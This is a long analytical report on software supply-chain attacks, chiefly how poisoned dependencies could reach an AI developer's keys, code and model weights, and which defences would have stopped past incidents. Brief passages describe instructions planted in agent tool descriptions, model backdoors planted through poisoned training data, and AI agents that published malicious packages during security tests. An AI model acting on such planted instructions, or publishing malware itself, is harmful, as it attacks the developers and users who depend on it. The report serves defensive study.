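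Both studies found that just under a third of intrusions began with an exploited software flaw (31 percent for Verizon and 32 percent for Mandiant). Since they agree so closely on that, most of the gap between 48 and 5 percent probably comes from how they count suppliers. Mandiant's figures are the better guide to supply-chain compromise in the sense used here, and they suggest that it is a minority route, well behind exploited flaws.

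If attackers go through suppliers because direct defenses are hard to beat, well-defended organizations should suffer a larger share of their intrusions that way. Verizon's industry figures give little support for this. Third parties were involved in 34 percent of breaches at financial and insurance companies, which tend to spend heavily on security, and in 61 percent at manufacturers. But this is a weak test, because Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries, and its broad definition of third-party involvement includes many cases that the argument doesn't cover. Neither study gives separate figures for well-defended organizations.

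The figures also predate the attacks of 2026. Verizon's cover November 2024 to October 2025, and Mandiant's cover calendar year 2025.

### What the record leaves out

Investigators can count only discovered intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a spy, the record of how the spy got in may be gone. Mandiant's percentages leave out cases with no identified route. They may therefore be least informative about patient spies, the attackers a hardened organization worries about most.

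Intruders also destroy evidence. Help Net Security reports that during the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used one engineer's account to delete records of the release workflow, leaving investigators with fewer logs.

Failed attempts are even harder to count. Somebody may have spent two years helping another open-source project without ever becoming a maintainer, and nobody would have had a reason to report it. Leaving out such failures makes the supplier path look easier than it is. If only one attempt in five like Jia Tan's gets as far as a malicious release, the expected effort per release is five times what the xz case suggests. Undetected successful attacks would have the opposite effect, making the path look less productive than it is. The public record does not show which error is larger.

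Much of what we know about the damage comes from the victims. Sharma writes in *The OpenAI TanStack incident* that OpenAI's statement about the attack matters but "also has a boundary". When a company says it has found no evidence of further access, the statement's value depends on what the company's logs would have recorded and how long investigators looked. Companies also often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In 2025, 52 percent of the organizations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence themselves, while 34 percent heard from outsiders and 14 percent from the attackers.

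Verizon, which collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, says a "culture of secrecy" often keeps it from learning the details of an incident. OpenAI, Grafana Labs and LiteLLM probably published more than they had to, so comparisons like this one may include them and omit less open companies that had worse losses.

Attacks that spread widely are also more likely to enter the public record. Thousands of people could examine the poisoned Axios and TanStack packages, and security companies continually scan public registries. If an intruder corrupts a program that a supplier wrote for one customer, hardly anyone outside the two companies has a chance to notice, and neither company has much reason to publicize it. The cryptocurrency theft became public, but a loss of $1.4 billion is hard to hide. A spy who used the same method to copy documents would leave no missing money to explain.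 The lack of narrowly aimed attacks in the table is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

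## What a poisoned dependency could reach inside an AI developer

As far as is publicly known, none of the attackers described so far reached an AI model's weights. How close a similar attack could get depends on which outside software an AI developer uses and which of its machines run that software.

### The outside code an AI developer runs

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) illustrates the scale of the supply chain with 48 open-source projects, including at least one for each job from collecting data to serving a finished model. A language model suggested candidates, and Cesarano and Monperrus kept only those whose use in real products they could confirm.

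The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including those packages' own dependencies brings the total to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of their own code, and the dependencies add nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

These figures do not describe any real company. A large lab's total could be lower if it uses fewer of these projects or writes its own replacements. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out graphics processor (GPU) drivers and covers only the direct dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

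The most familiar layer is the Python and JavaScript packages that engineers install for experiments, websites and internal tools. Below it are the frameworks that train and run models, including PyTorch, one of the best known. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, reports that in 2022 an attacker used PyPI to replace torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's "nightly" test builds for Linux, with a malicious package that took sensitive data from the machines it infected. A training framework has to read a model's weights, so a malicious dependency of the framework can run where those weights are loaded.

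A lower layer contains the drivers, the containers that programs run in, and the systems that collect logs. Every stage of the work uses it. In Cesarano and Monperrus's example, this layer accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects. Build runners, the machines in a build pipeline, also serve many projects at once.

AI developers also download models made by others. Some model file formats contain instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. In February 2024, researchers reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that ran malicious code this way.

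Developers know about the problem. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts among about 2.2 million discussions of AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. They read a sample of 753, and incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent complaints. The posts are about public projects, and a lab's internal problems may be different.

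Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, now install software too. An agent that needs a library to finish a task may download it without asking, using whatever access the developer has given it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes add-ons made for agents, including "skills", which are packaged abilities that an agent installs, and servers that offer tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent trusts each tool's written description, so an attacker can put harmful instructions there and leave the tool's code clean. A scanner that checks only the code would miss them.

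Agents can be attackers too. During security tests in 2026, some AI agents published malicious packages or tried to.

### What lies nearest to a developer's laptop

A poisoned package usually runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so it first reaches whatever that person uses every day. API keys, the passwords that programs use for outside services, are the easiest to take. They are often stored in files on the developer's machine, and they are short enough for malware to send out hundreds in one small message. The malicious versions of Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack all searched for credentials like these.

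Source code is almost as easy to reach, because an engineer's laptop normally holds copies of some repositories and a login that opens others. The TanStack attack reached private repositories at OpenAI and Mistral AI this way.

The code may be more valuable than its exposure suggests. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A developer can guard its weights in one place, but RAND notes that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A competitor with enough computing power might prefer a good training method to a finished model that will soon be out of date.

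Signing keys should be harder to reach, on a protected build system that ordinary employees can't access, but in practice they can be more exposed. OpenAI's were accessible to a build workflow in one incident and stored in source-code repositories in the next.

Training data is mostly kept on large storage systems. Much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so a thief could get some of it elsewhere. The private part is more valuable, but the developer may not have the only copy, because suppliers such as Mercor keep copies of the material they produce.

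The weights are normally the hardest of these assets to reach from an ordinary development machine, but a careless developer can change that order. RAND warns about backups, leftover files from training and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. An intruder who finds one of these doesn't have to get past the defenses around the main copy.

### Between the laptop and the weights

Malware on a researcher's laptop would need the researcher's login to connect to the data center servers that hold the model weights. As with the 3CX employee's computer, a second login step might not stop it.

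Even then, the researcher may be able to use the model without being able to copy it. RAND recommends giving most people an interface that accepts text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further would get a somewhat broader interface but still could not read the weights directly. At least two people would have to approve any change to the interface's code. Malware on the laptop could then query the model, but it could not simply download the weights.

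A poisoned dependency can skip all these steps if the developer installs it on the servers themselves. A training program loads the weights into memory, and every package in that program usually has the same access. Malware in one of those packages is already past the login and the restricted interface. RAND therefore advises that code with access to the weights should contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. This advice is difficult to follow, and RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies.

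An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out, and their size makes this easier to detect. In 2024 RAND put the largest models at a terabyte or more. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A transfer that large should stand out on a server that normally sends only text, whereas a stolen API key is small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

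The developer can also limit how much data may leave per hour. In one of RAND's examples the limit is 400 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to steal. The thief may not need the whole terabyte, because a less precise copy of the weights can work nearly as well, and part of a model might be useful. RAND suggests assuming that the useful size is a tenth of the full size or less. Stealing a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

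Such a strict limit gets in the way of research. In another of RAND's examples, up to 50 researchers may each take out one gigabyte a month. A single dishonest employee could do little with that allowance, but a poisoned package could infect a tool that all 50 use. Their combined 50 gigabytes a month would be enough to remove a 250-gigabyte copy of the weights in five months if nobody noticed. RAND also suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which would prevent this, but for a one-terabyte model the cap would leave each of the 50 researchers about 17 megabytes a month.

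The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping a thief. Both could be right about different jobs, since a server that only answers customers' questions can manage with a low limit, but a researcher studying the inside of a model may need to take out a lot of data.

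The size of the weights also protects them less inside the data center. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the machines in a training cluster exchange so much data that inspecting traffic and dividing up the network work less well than elsewhere. A copy of the weights moving from one server to another might look like normal training. An intruder who controls the systems that manage the cluster's hardware may also be able to spread across the whole cluster. The best place to detect a theft is therefore where data leaves the cluster.

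### Changing a model instead of stealing it

Limits on outbound data don't stop an intruder from tampering with a model, because tampering doesn't require sending out anything large. The change can be small and made at many points. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists poisoned training data, altered weights and malicious adapters, which are add-on files that adjust a model's behavior. A poisoned package in the training program could also change how the model learns.

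An attacker would usually aim to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research in which a model with a backdoor passed its standard tests. In another experiment they cite, corrupting 0.01 percent of the training examples, or 100 in a million, was enough to plant a backdoor. That experiment used models that learn by matching related items, such as pictures and captions, so the result may not apply to large language models.

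A model is harder to check for tampering than ordinary software. Comparing separate builds, as SolarWinds now does, won't work for a model, because two untampered training runs produce different weights. A hash can show that the weights haven't changed since it was computed, but not that the training went as the developer intended.

Cleaning up can also be difficult. In 2023 researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned pictures, and nobody could list all the models trained on it. A lab that found poisoned data in its own collection would probably have better records, but it would still have to work out which models had used the data and whether to retrain them. In the discussions Nguyen and colleagues studied, fixes for problems with models and data were scarce.

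Tampering also has drawbacks for the attacker. A thief who gets the weights can use them immediately, but a saboteur has to understand the training process, make the change at the right time and hope that later training doesn't remove it. Even then, the backdoor is useful only if the attacker's targets use the model. This probably makes tampering less attractive to criminals than to an intelligence service. No one has publicly reported that any of the attacks described above altered a model, though a well-made backdoor would be hard to find.

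### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is a common reference for how well a developer should protect its weights. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What the developer should require of software and its suppliers |
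|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Have the security team review every new supplier |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Keep track of all installed software; confirm that any supplier who could get at sensitive material is as secure as the developer |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run only approved programs; use only software that meets SLSA level 3, and check its dependencies separately |
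| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Write the software in-house or get it from an extremely reliable source |

The SLSA requirement at SL4 would not have kept out the poisoned TanStack packages, which reportedly met SLSA level 3. RAND had warned that SLSA does not rule out tampered source code or a malicious supplier, and called it "far from a guarantee". SL4 would also require a developer to review each program before approving it, and that review might have kept the packages out.

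RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought developers would probably need help from the national security community and that some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

Later work has extended the security levels in RAND's 2024 report. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights has five levels of its own and lists 44 kinds of attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level of the 2024 report into a standard for AI data centers. Its first version concentrates on what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national program to reach that level. The program would protect models from malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft, which was all the 2024 report covered.

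### When a supplier is weaker than its customer

Suppose a developer's own defenses could stop a criminal syndicate, as SL3 requires, but it uses a package maintained by one volunteer whose laptop is secure only against amateurs. A moderately skilled group takes over the volunteer's account, and the group's code enters the developer's systems with the next update. If that is possible, a security level defined by the attacker's skill seems to overstate how well the developer is protected. The TanStack attack on OpenAI looks somewhat like this, although outsiders don't know which level any part of OpenAI would meet.

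RAND's security levels account for attacks through suppliers. At SL3, a supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. A developer that gives the volunteer's package such access is therefore not at SL3, however good its own defenses are. RAND also assumes that intruders will sometimes get in, so it calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, each able to protect the weights if the other fails completely, and four at SL4.

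This answers the objection well, but it makes SL3 very hard to reach. No developer can examine the security of everyone behind 11,508 packages, and many of the volunteers who maintain them have no security team to answer the developer's questions. The requirement is manageable only if most packages never run near sensitive material.

It therefore makes more sense to assign a security level to one system, such as the servers that hold the weights, than to a whole company, and RAND defines its levels this way. A developer might keep its weights at SL3 while its engineers' laptops, with their thousands of packages, are at SL2 or below. But RAND's rule about suppliers covers all sensitive material, so under a strict reading it applies to any laptop with confidential source code. Probably no large AI developer could meet that standard.

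The levels may also underestimate attackers who try many times. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed, and generally assigned a defense to the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance. As a hypothetical example, if attackers poisoned 20 packages, each with an independent 5 percent chance of getting into a particular developer, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 percent. In practice, packages poisoned by the same worm are not independent. RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts increase the chance of success. Its estimates also assumed a victim with only basic defenses, so the chances against a well-defended lab should be lower.

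The levels are still valid despite the objection. But to claim SL3 for its weights, a developer has to show that it knows which outside code can reach them, in addition to having good defenses against direct attack.

### What AI developers say about their defenses

The controls OpenAI announced after the Axios and TanStack attacks, such as a minimum age for new packages, mainly aim to keep malicious code out. Protecting model weights also requires stopping any malicious code that does get in from sending the weights out.

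*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes Google's approach in more general terms, covering SLSA, records of where models and data came from, and Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that controls which software may run on the company's servers. It also warns about shared models that steal data or install backdoors. The paper discusses attacks from 2023 and early 2024, so Google's practice may have changed since.

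Some labs are also helping to write stricter rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, decision-makers from AI labs are among more than 50 participants working on a plan and a standard for SL5, including supply-chain security. Taking part shows interest but does not commit a lab to meeting the standard.

The risk to the weights depends mostly on which packages run on the servers that load them, how much data those servers may send out, and whether anyone would stop a large transfer in time. Outsiders can't check these details. They also can't tell how widely a company has applied the controls it announces, which mattered at OpenAI.

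Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a full description of the defenses would help an attacker. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly publish everything. But it recommends outside reviews from SL2 upward and, at SL3, a test in which an expert team attacks the system with access to its design and code. A developer could say who carried out such a test, whether the team was allowed to start from a poisoned package, and whether it got the weights out, without explaining how the defenses work.

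## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

No single control would have stopped all seven attacks compared earlier. Most controls are meant to keep malicious code out of an organization, while a few limit what it can do once inside.

In the table, "stopped" means the control, properly applied, would probably have defeated the attack as the attackers carried it out. "Slowed" means it would have delayed the attack or reduced the damage, and "missed" means it would have made little difference. These ratings are judgments about hypothetical events, and some depend on conditions explained below.

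| Control | Acts on | SolarWinds | Kaseya | 3CX | xz utils | LiteLLM, March | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Entry | Slowed | Missed | Slowed | Slowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Seven-day minimum release age | Entry | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Signature checks | Entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
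| Provenance checks | Entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Stopped, if releases normally carried provenance | Stopped, if releases normally carried provenance | Missed |
| Independent rebuilding | Entry | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Depends on the source used | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Separate signing and publishing systems | Entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Slowed | Stopped |
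| Short-lived credentials | Both | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Slowed | Slowed | Missed |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Onward movement | Stopped | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed |
| Isolation of the most valuable systems | Onward movement | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |

### Pinning and waiting

Pinning keeps a project on a version it already uses. In March, the two malicious versions of LiteLLM were downloaded 46,996 times in 46 minutes, according to Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI's download records, reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). Hnyk also found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not pin it in a way that would have kept those versions out.

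A pinned project still has to update eventually, and pinning doesn't tell its developers when that is safe. A minimum release age gives them a simple rule. If they wait a fixed time before installing any new version, a malicious release can reach them only if its exposure window is longer than the wait:

remaining exposure = exposure window − waiting period (or zero, if the wait is longer)

The table applies this to a seven-day wait.

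| Malicious release | Exposure window | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes to detection | None |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 to 46 minutes | None |
| Axios, March 2026 | Just under 3 hours | None |
| TanStack, May 2026 | About half an hour to detection, hours to removal | None |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 29 days | 22 days |
| xz utils, 2024 | 34 days | 27 days |
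| SUNBURST, 2020 | About 264 days from signing | About 257 days |

Waiting one day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM versions, even if they were available for about three hours, as Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports.

An automated build usually remains exposed until the registry removes the malicious package, because it may keep installing the package after researchers publish a warning.

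Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody else examines it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users notice a malicious release after 1,000 installations and that a popular package normally gets 10,000 an hour. Users then find the problem in six minutes. If 90 percent of them wait a week, discovery takes an hour, and if 99 percent wait, it takes ten hours. Those who wait are still safe. But if everyone waits and nobody inspects the package during that week, they will all install the malicious release when the week ends.

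Security companies can scan a package before it harms anyone, which probably explains how researchers caught the Tensorlake release so quickly. But the first person known to have discovered the March attack on LiteLLM was a user whose computer froze because of a mistake in the malware. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed. Scanners might eventually have found it, but nobody knows whether they would have done so in less than a week.

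Waiting also delays security fixes. On 11 July 2021, nine days after the attack began, Kaseya released its fix to customers who ran their own servers. A strict seven-day rule would have left the flaw open until 18 July, even though criminals already knew how to use it. The usual answer is to exempt urgent fixes, but then somebody has to decide which releases qualify.

### How many projects wait

In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period, or "cooldown", to Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (about 9 percent) had adopted a cooldown. Adoption grew fastest in March and April, perhaps partly because of the Axios attack.

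Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 projects whose reasons the researchers could identify. Many maintainers had acted on a warning from an automated checker. Such warnings may spread the practice with little effort, since a checker can give the same advice to thousands of projects.

The most common setting was a seven-day wait. GitHub later made three days the default for ordinary Dependabot updates and left security updates immediate. Tanaka and colleagues did not establish whether either period was best. The cases here give little reason to prefer seven days to three, because none of the windows in the table falls between three and seven days. However, a longer wait would give researchers more time to find carefully hidden malware.

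Dependabot's cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package directly needs a similar setting in the package manager, the program that downloads packages. The widely used package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv now offer one. The two infected devices at OpenAI did not yet have such a setting.

Some new tools push developers toward the newest release instead. *YUL* (2026) describes a program that stops coding agents from using outdated packages. It rejects an exact pin on any version older than the newest in the registry. If a developer had used it during the March attack on LiteLLM, it would have rejected a pin on 1.82.6, the last safe version, and suggested a malicious one. The program could avoid this by ignoring releases less than a few days old.

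### Why provenance failed at TanStack

A signature check would have missed every attack in the table, since the malware came through keys, accounts or tools that the victims already trusted. The check is still worth making because it can detect a file that an intruder has replaced on a download server without getting the signing key.

To check provenance, the customer compares a package's signed build record with the repository and pipeline that should have produced it, and rejects any release that doesn't match or has no record. The TanStack packages passed this check because the attacker's code ran inside the real release pipeline.

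SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes press reports that the compromised packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which authenticates the build record but does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another. The TanStack attacker got into the release pipeline by placing false entries in a cache that another build used, which Level 3 requires platforms to prevent.

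The organization behind the standard has an interest in showing that the standard did not fail, but its claim is easy to check because the rule about caches is in the specification. RAND's SL4, which requires SLSA Level 3, would therefore have excluded the TanStack packages, provided that the customer checked how the platform worked and did not rely on the label used in the press.

According to SLSA, a project on GitHub reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own. Customers then depend less on each project's developers and more on whoever controls the shared workflow.

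Isolating the build pipeline also does not stop malicious code in the official source, because even a perfectly isolated pipeline builds whatever the source contains. In August 2026, attackers compromised keyv, cacheable and related JavaScript packages, which together had about 515 million weekly downloads. *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (Raj, 2026) reports that someone added the malware to the project's main branch, and the project's normal pipeline then published packages with valid signatures and provenance.

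SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which record facts such as whether the project met its review requirements. A customer could use those records to reject a release containing unreviewed changes, but few organizations have the staff to check them for every dependency. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could check them once and publish a signed summary for everyone else.

It is less clear whether provenance would have stopped the Axios attack. The blog AutoDoc Security Notes argues that a provenance check would have caught it, because genuine releases came from a verified pipeline and the malicious ones had no provenance. Adventures in Nodeland, a programming blog, implies that Axios did not publish through such a pipeline and argues that doing so would not have helped, since an attacker acting as the maintainer would also have received valid provenance.

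If the first blog is right about Axios's normal releases, a check would have stopped the actual attack. The second blog is right that the attackers could have adapted, but they would have had to use the project's pipeline, where other contributors had a better chance of noticing.

### What an independent rebuild would have shown

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild a program and compare the result with what the supplier published. Many programs need some work before this is possible, because compilers often include details such as the time of the build in the file.

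Comparing separate builds of Orion would have exposed SUNSPOT, which is why SolarWinds now makes this comparison. Customers could not have done it because they didn't have the source code, so SolarWinds or an outside firm it trusted would have had to.

Rebuilding xz from Tan's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the matching files would have looked reassuring. Rebuilding from the public repository would have left the backdoor out, so comparing the two builds could have exposed Tan, but only if somebody had thought to make both.

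Rebuilding would also have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases, whose code did not match the public source. At TanStack, a rebuilder would not have shared the poisoned cache. According to SLSA, customers can also download packages from the rebuilder instead of the original project, so a problem in the project's pipeline does not reach them. They then have to trust the rebuilder. Rebuilding would not have stopped the keyv attack, because even an honest rebuilder would have reproduced the malware.

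### Signing systems and credentials

A separate signing or publishing system keeps the keys on machines that ordinary builds and employees cannot reach. That would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM as it was carried out, and the TanStack attacker would have had no token to steal from memory. But a separate system would still sign or publish a program that was compromised before reaching it. SUNBURST was in Orion before SolarWinds signed it, and a more careful TanStack attacker could have altered the packages and let the project publish them normally.

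Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The attackers poisoned Trivy on 19 March and published the malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March, so a token that expired after an hour might well have been useless by then. At TanStack, the token was already short-lived, but the attacker used it immediately.

npm retired its permanent "classic" publishing tokens in December 2025, a sensible change that did not prevent the Axios attack three months later. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer can often wait for the maintainer to log in. TanStack's postmortem, as reproduced by traeai, observed that its packages had seven listed maintainers, which gave thieves seven people to target.

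Revoking a stolen credential quickly usually helps, but according to Mishcon de Reya, the Tensorlake malware monitored stolen GitHub tokens and under certain circumstances could erase the user's home directory if someone revoked one. Researchers advised victims to remove the monitoring program before revoking any tokens, although this delay gives the thief more time to use them.

### When nobody knows about the compromise

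A patient attacker can defeat most controls on entry. Malware can stay hidden until the waiting period for a new release has ended, and signatures and provenance only confirm that the software came from a supplier the customer already trusts. Rebuilding the software from source helps against tampering with the build, as at SolarWinds, but not against a malicious change in the source. Controls on onward movement are more useful in these cases because they restrict a program whether or not anyone suspects it.

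One such control is blocking outbound traffic, which is most reliable when a machine may contact only a short list of approved addresses. Blocking internet access protected some SolarWinds customers from SUNBURST. A similar rule could have stopped the malware in LiteLLM on a gateway that needed to contact only a few model providers, or kept the Axios installer from downloading its backdoor in OpenAI's signing workflow.

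Blocking only known malicious addresses is a weaker defence. The TanStack malware sent stolen data through the network of Session, an encrypted messaging service, so there was no attacker-run server to block. The Tensorlake malware could look up the current address of its operators' server in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, so the operators could move to a new server without publishing another package.

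Limiting outbound connections to a list of approved addresses is hard on a developer's laptop, which needs access to code repositories, registries and much of the web. The compromised 3CX app began by downloading files from GitHub, which many companies would have allowed. Outbound rules would not have helped against the xz backdoor either, since the attackers would have connected to the server themselves.

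Isolation means putting the most valuable systems behind separate accounts, networks and machines. It would have reduced the damage in every case, provided the compromised program did not run on the isolated system. After the TanStack attack on Grafana Labs, Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the repositories that supplied the company's users. This is encouraging but doesn't show that isolation protected the repositories, because attackers who want a ransom may have no interest in altering code.

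Isolation has to include the systems that manage identities. A separate network alone would not have stopped the SolarWinds intruders, who could create false credentials. They also had months to look for a forgotten connection or an account with too much access. Isolation therefore works best when combined with the kind of monitoring that caught the unexpected phone registration at FireEye.

### Government rules and money for maintainers

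After the SolarWinds attack, the US government began requiring its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what assurance they needed. The change reduced paperwork but weakened a common minimum for suppliers. An attestation alone would not have revealed SUNSPOT, because SolarWinds could have described its practices honestly without knowing that the malware was altering its builds.

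The EU has taken a stricter approach with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most products sold in the EU that contain software. Manufacturers must take care when they choose outside components and must provide security updates. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

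A reporting deadline might have shortened the week in which 3CX dismissed its customers' alarms, if the company had recognized them as signs of an incident. It would not have helped with a compromise the supplier hadn't yet discovered. The law also largely exempts volunteers who publish software without a commercial purpose, so Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, would have had no such duties. This is reasonable, since legal work would only have added to his burden, but it leaves companies responsible for carefully choosing which of this software they use.

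Funding might have helped Collin more than rules would. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on widely used open-source software, and GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers money and security training. A paid colleague could have relieved the pressure that Tan exploited. But if a fund had asked Collin in 2022 whom to hire, it might well have paid Jia Tan. The benefit of such funding is also hard to measure, because it consists mainly of attacks that never happen.

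### The case against heavy controls

Strict controls take a lot of people to run. Suppose an AI developer uses the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, each package has one new version a month, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each version. Reviewing them all would take about 1,900 hours a month, the work of twelve full-time reviewers. The release rate and review time are invented, but ten minutes is a low estimate and would hardly have been enough to find the backdoor in xz.

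They also slow research. An engineer may need a new release that supports the latest hardware or fixes a fault in a training run. If approval takes a week each time, engineers will look for ways around the rule, perhaps by copying the code into their own project. The copy then won't appear in the company's inventory or receive security fixes automatically.

Security settings can fail too. Tanaka and colleagues found two projects in which a cooldown setting, meant to make updates safer, stopped Dependabot from running because Dependabot did not yet support it. The maintainers removed the setting, then restored it once Dependabot added support.

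Security tools add to the supply chain. Scanners and provenance checkers need access to the code they protect, and companies often run them in pipelines that also hold passwords. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began with Trivy and later reached KICS, another security scanner, before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. Scanners should therefore have the same restrictions as other outside code.

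These are good arguments against applying every control everywhere, but they apply much less to a short waiting period with an exception for urgent fixes. The wait adds little burden and would have stopped the poisoned packages in the 2026 cases. Manual review, independent rebuilding and strict limits on outbound traffic make more sense for a few systems, such as those that sign software or load model weights. Researchers can keep working quickly on other machines, as long as malware on those machines can't easily reach the protected ones.
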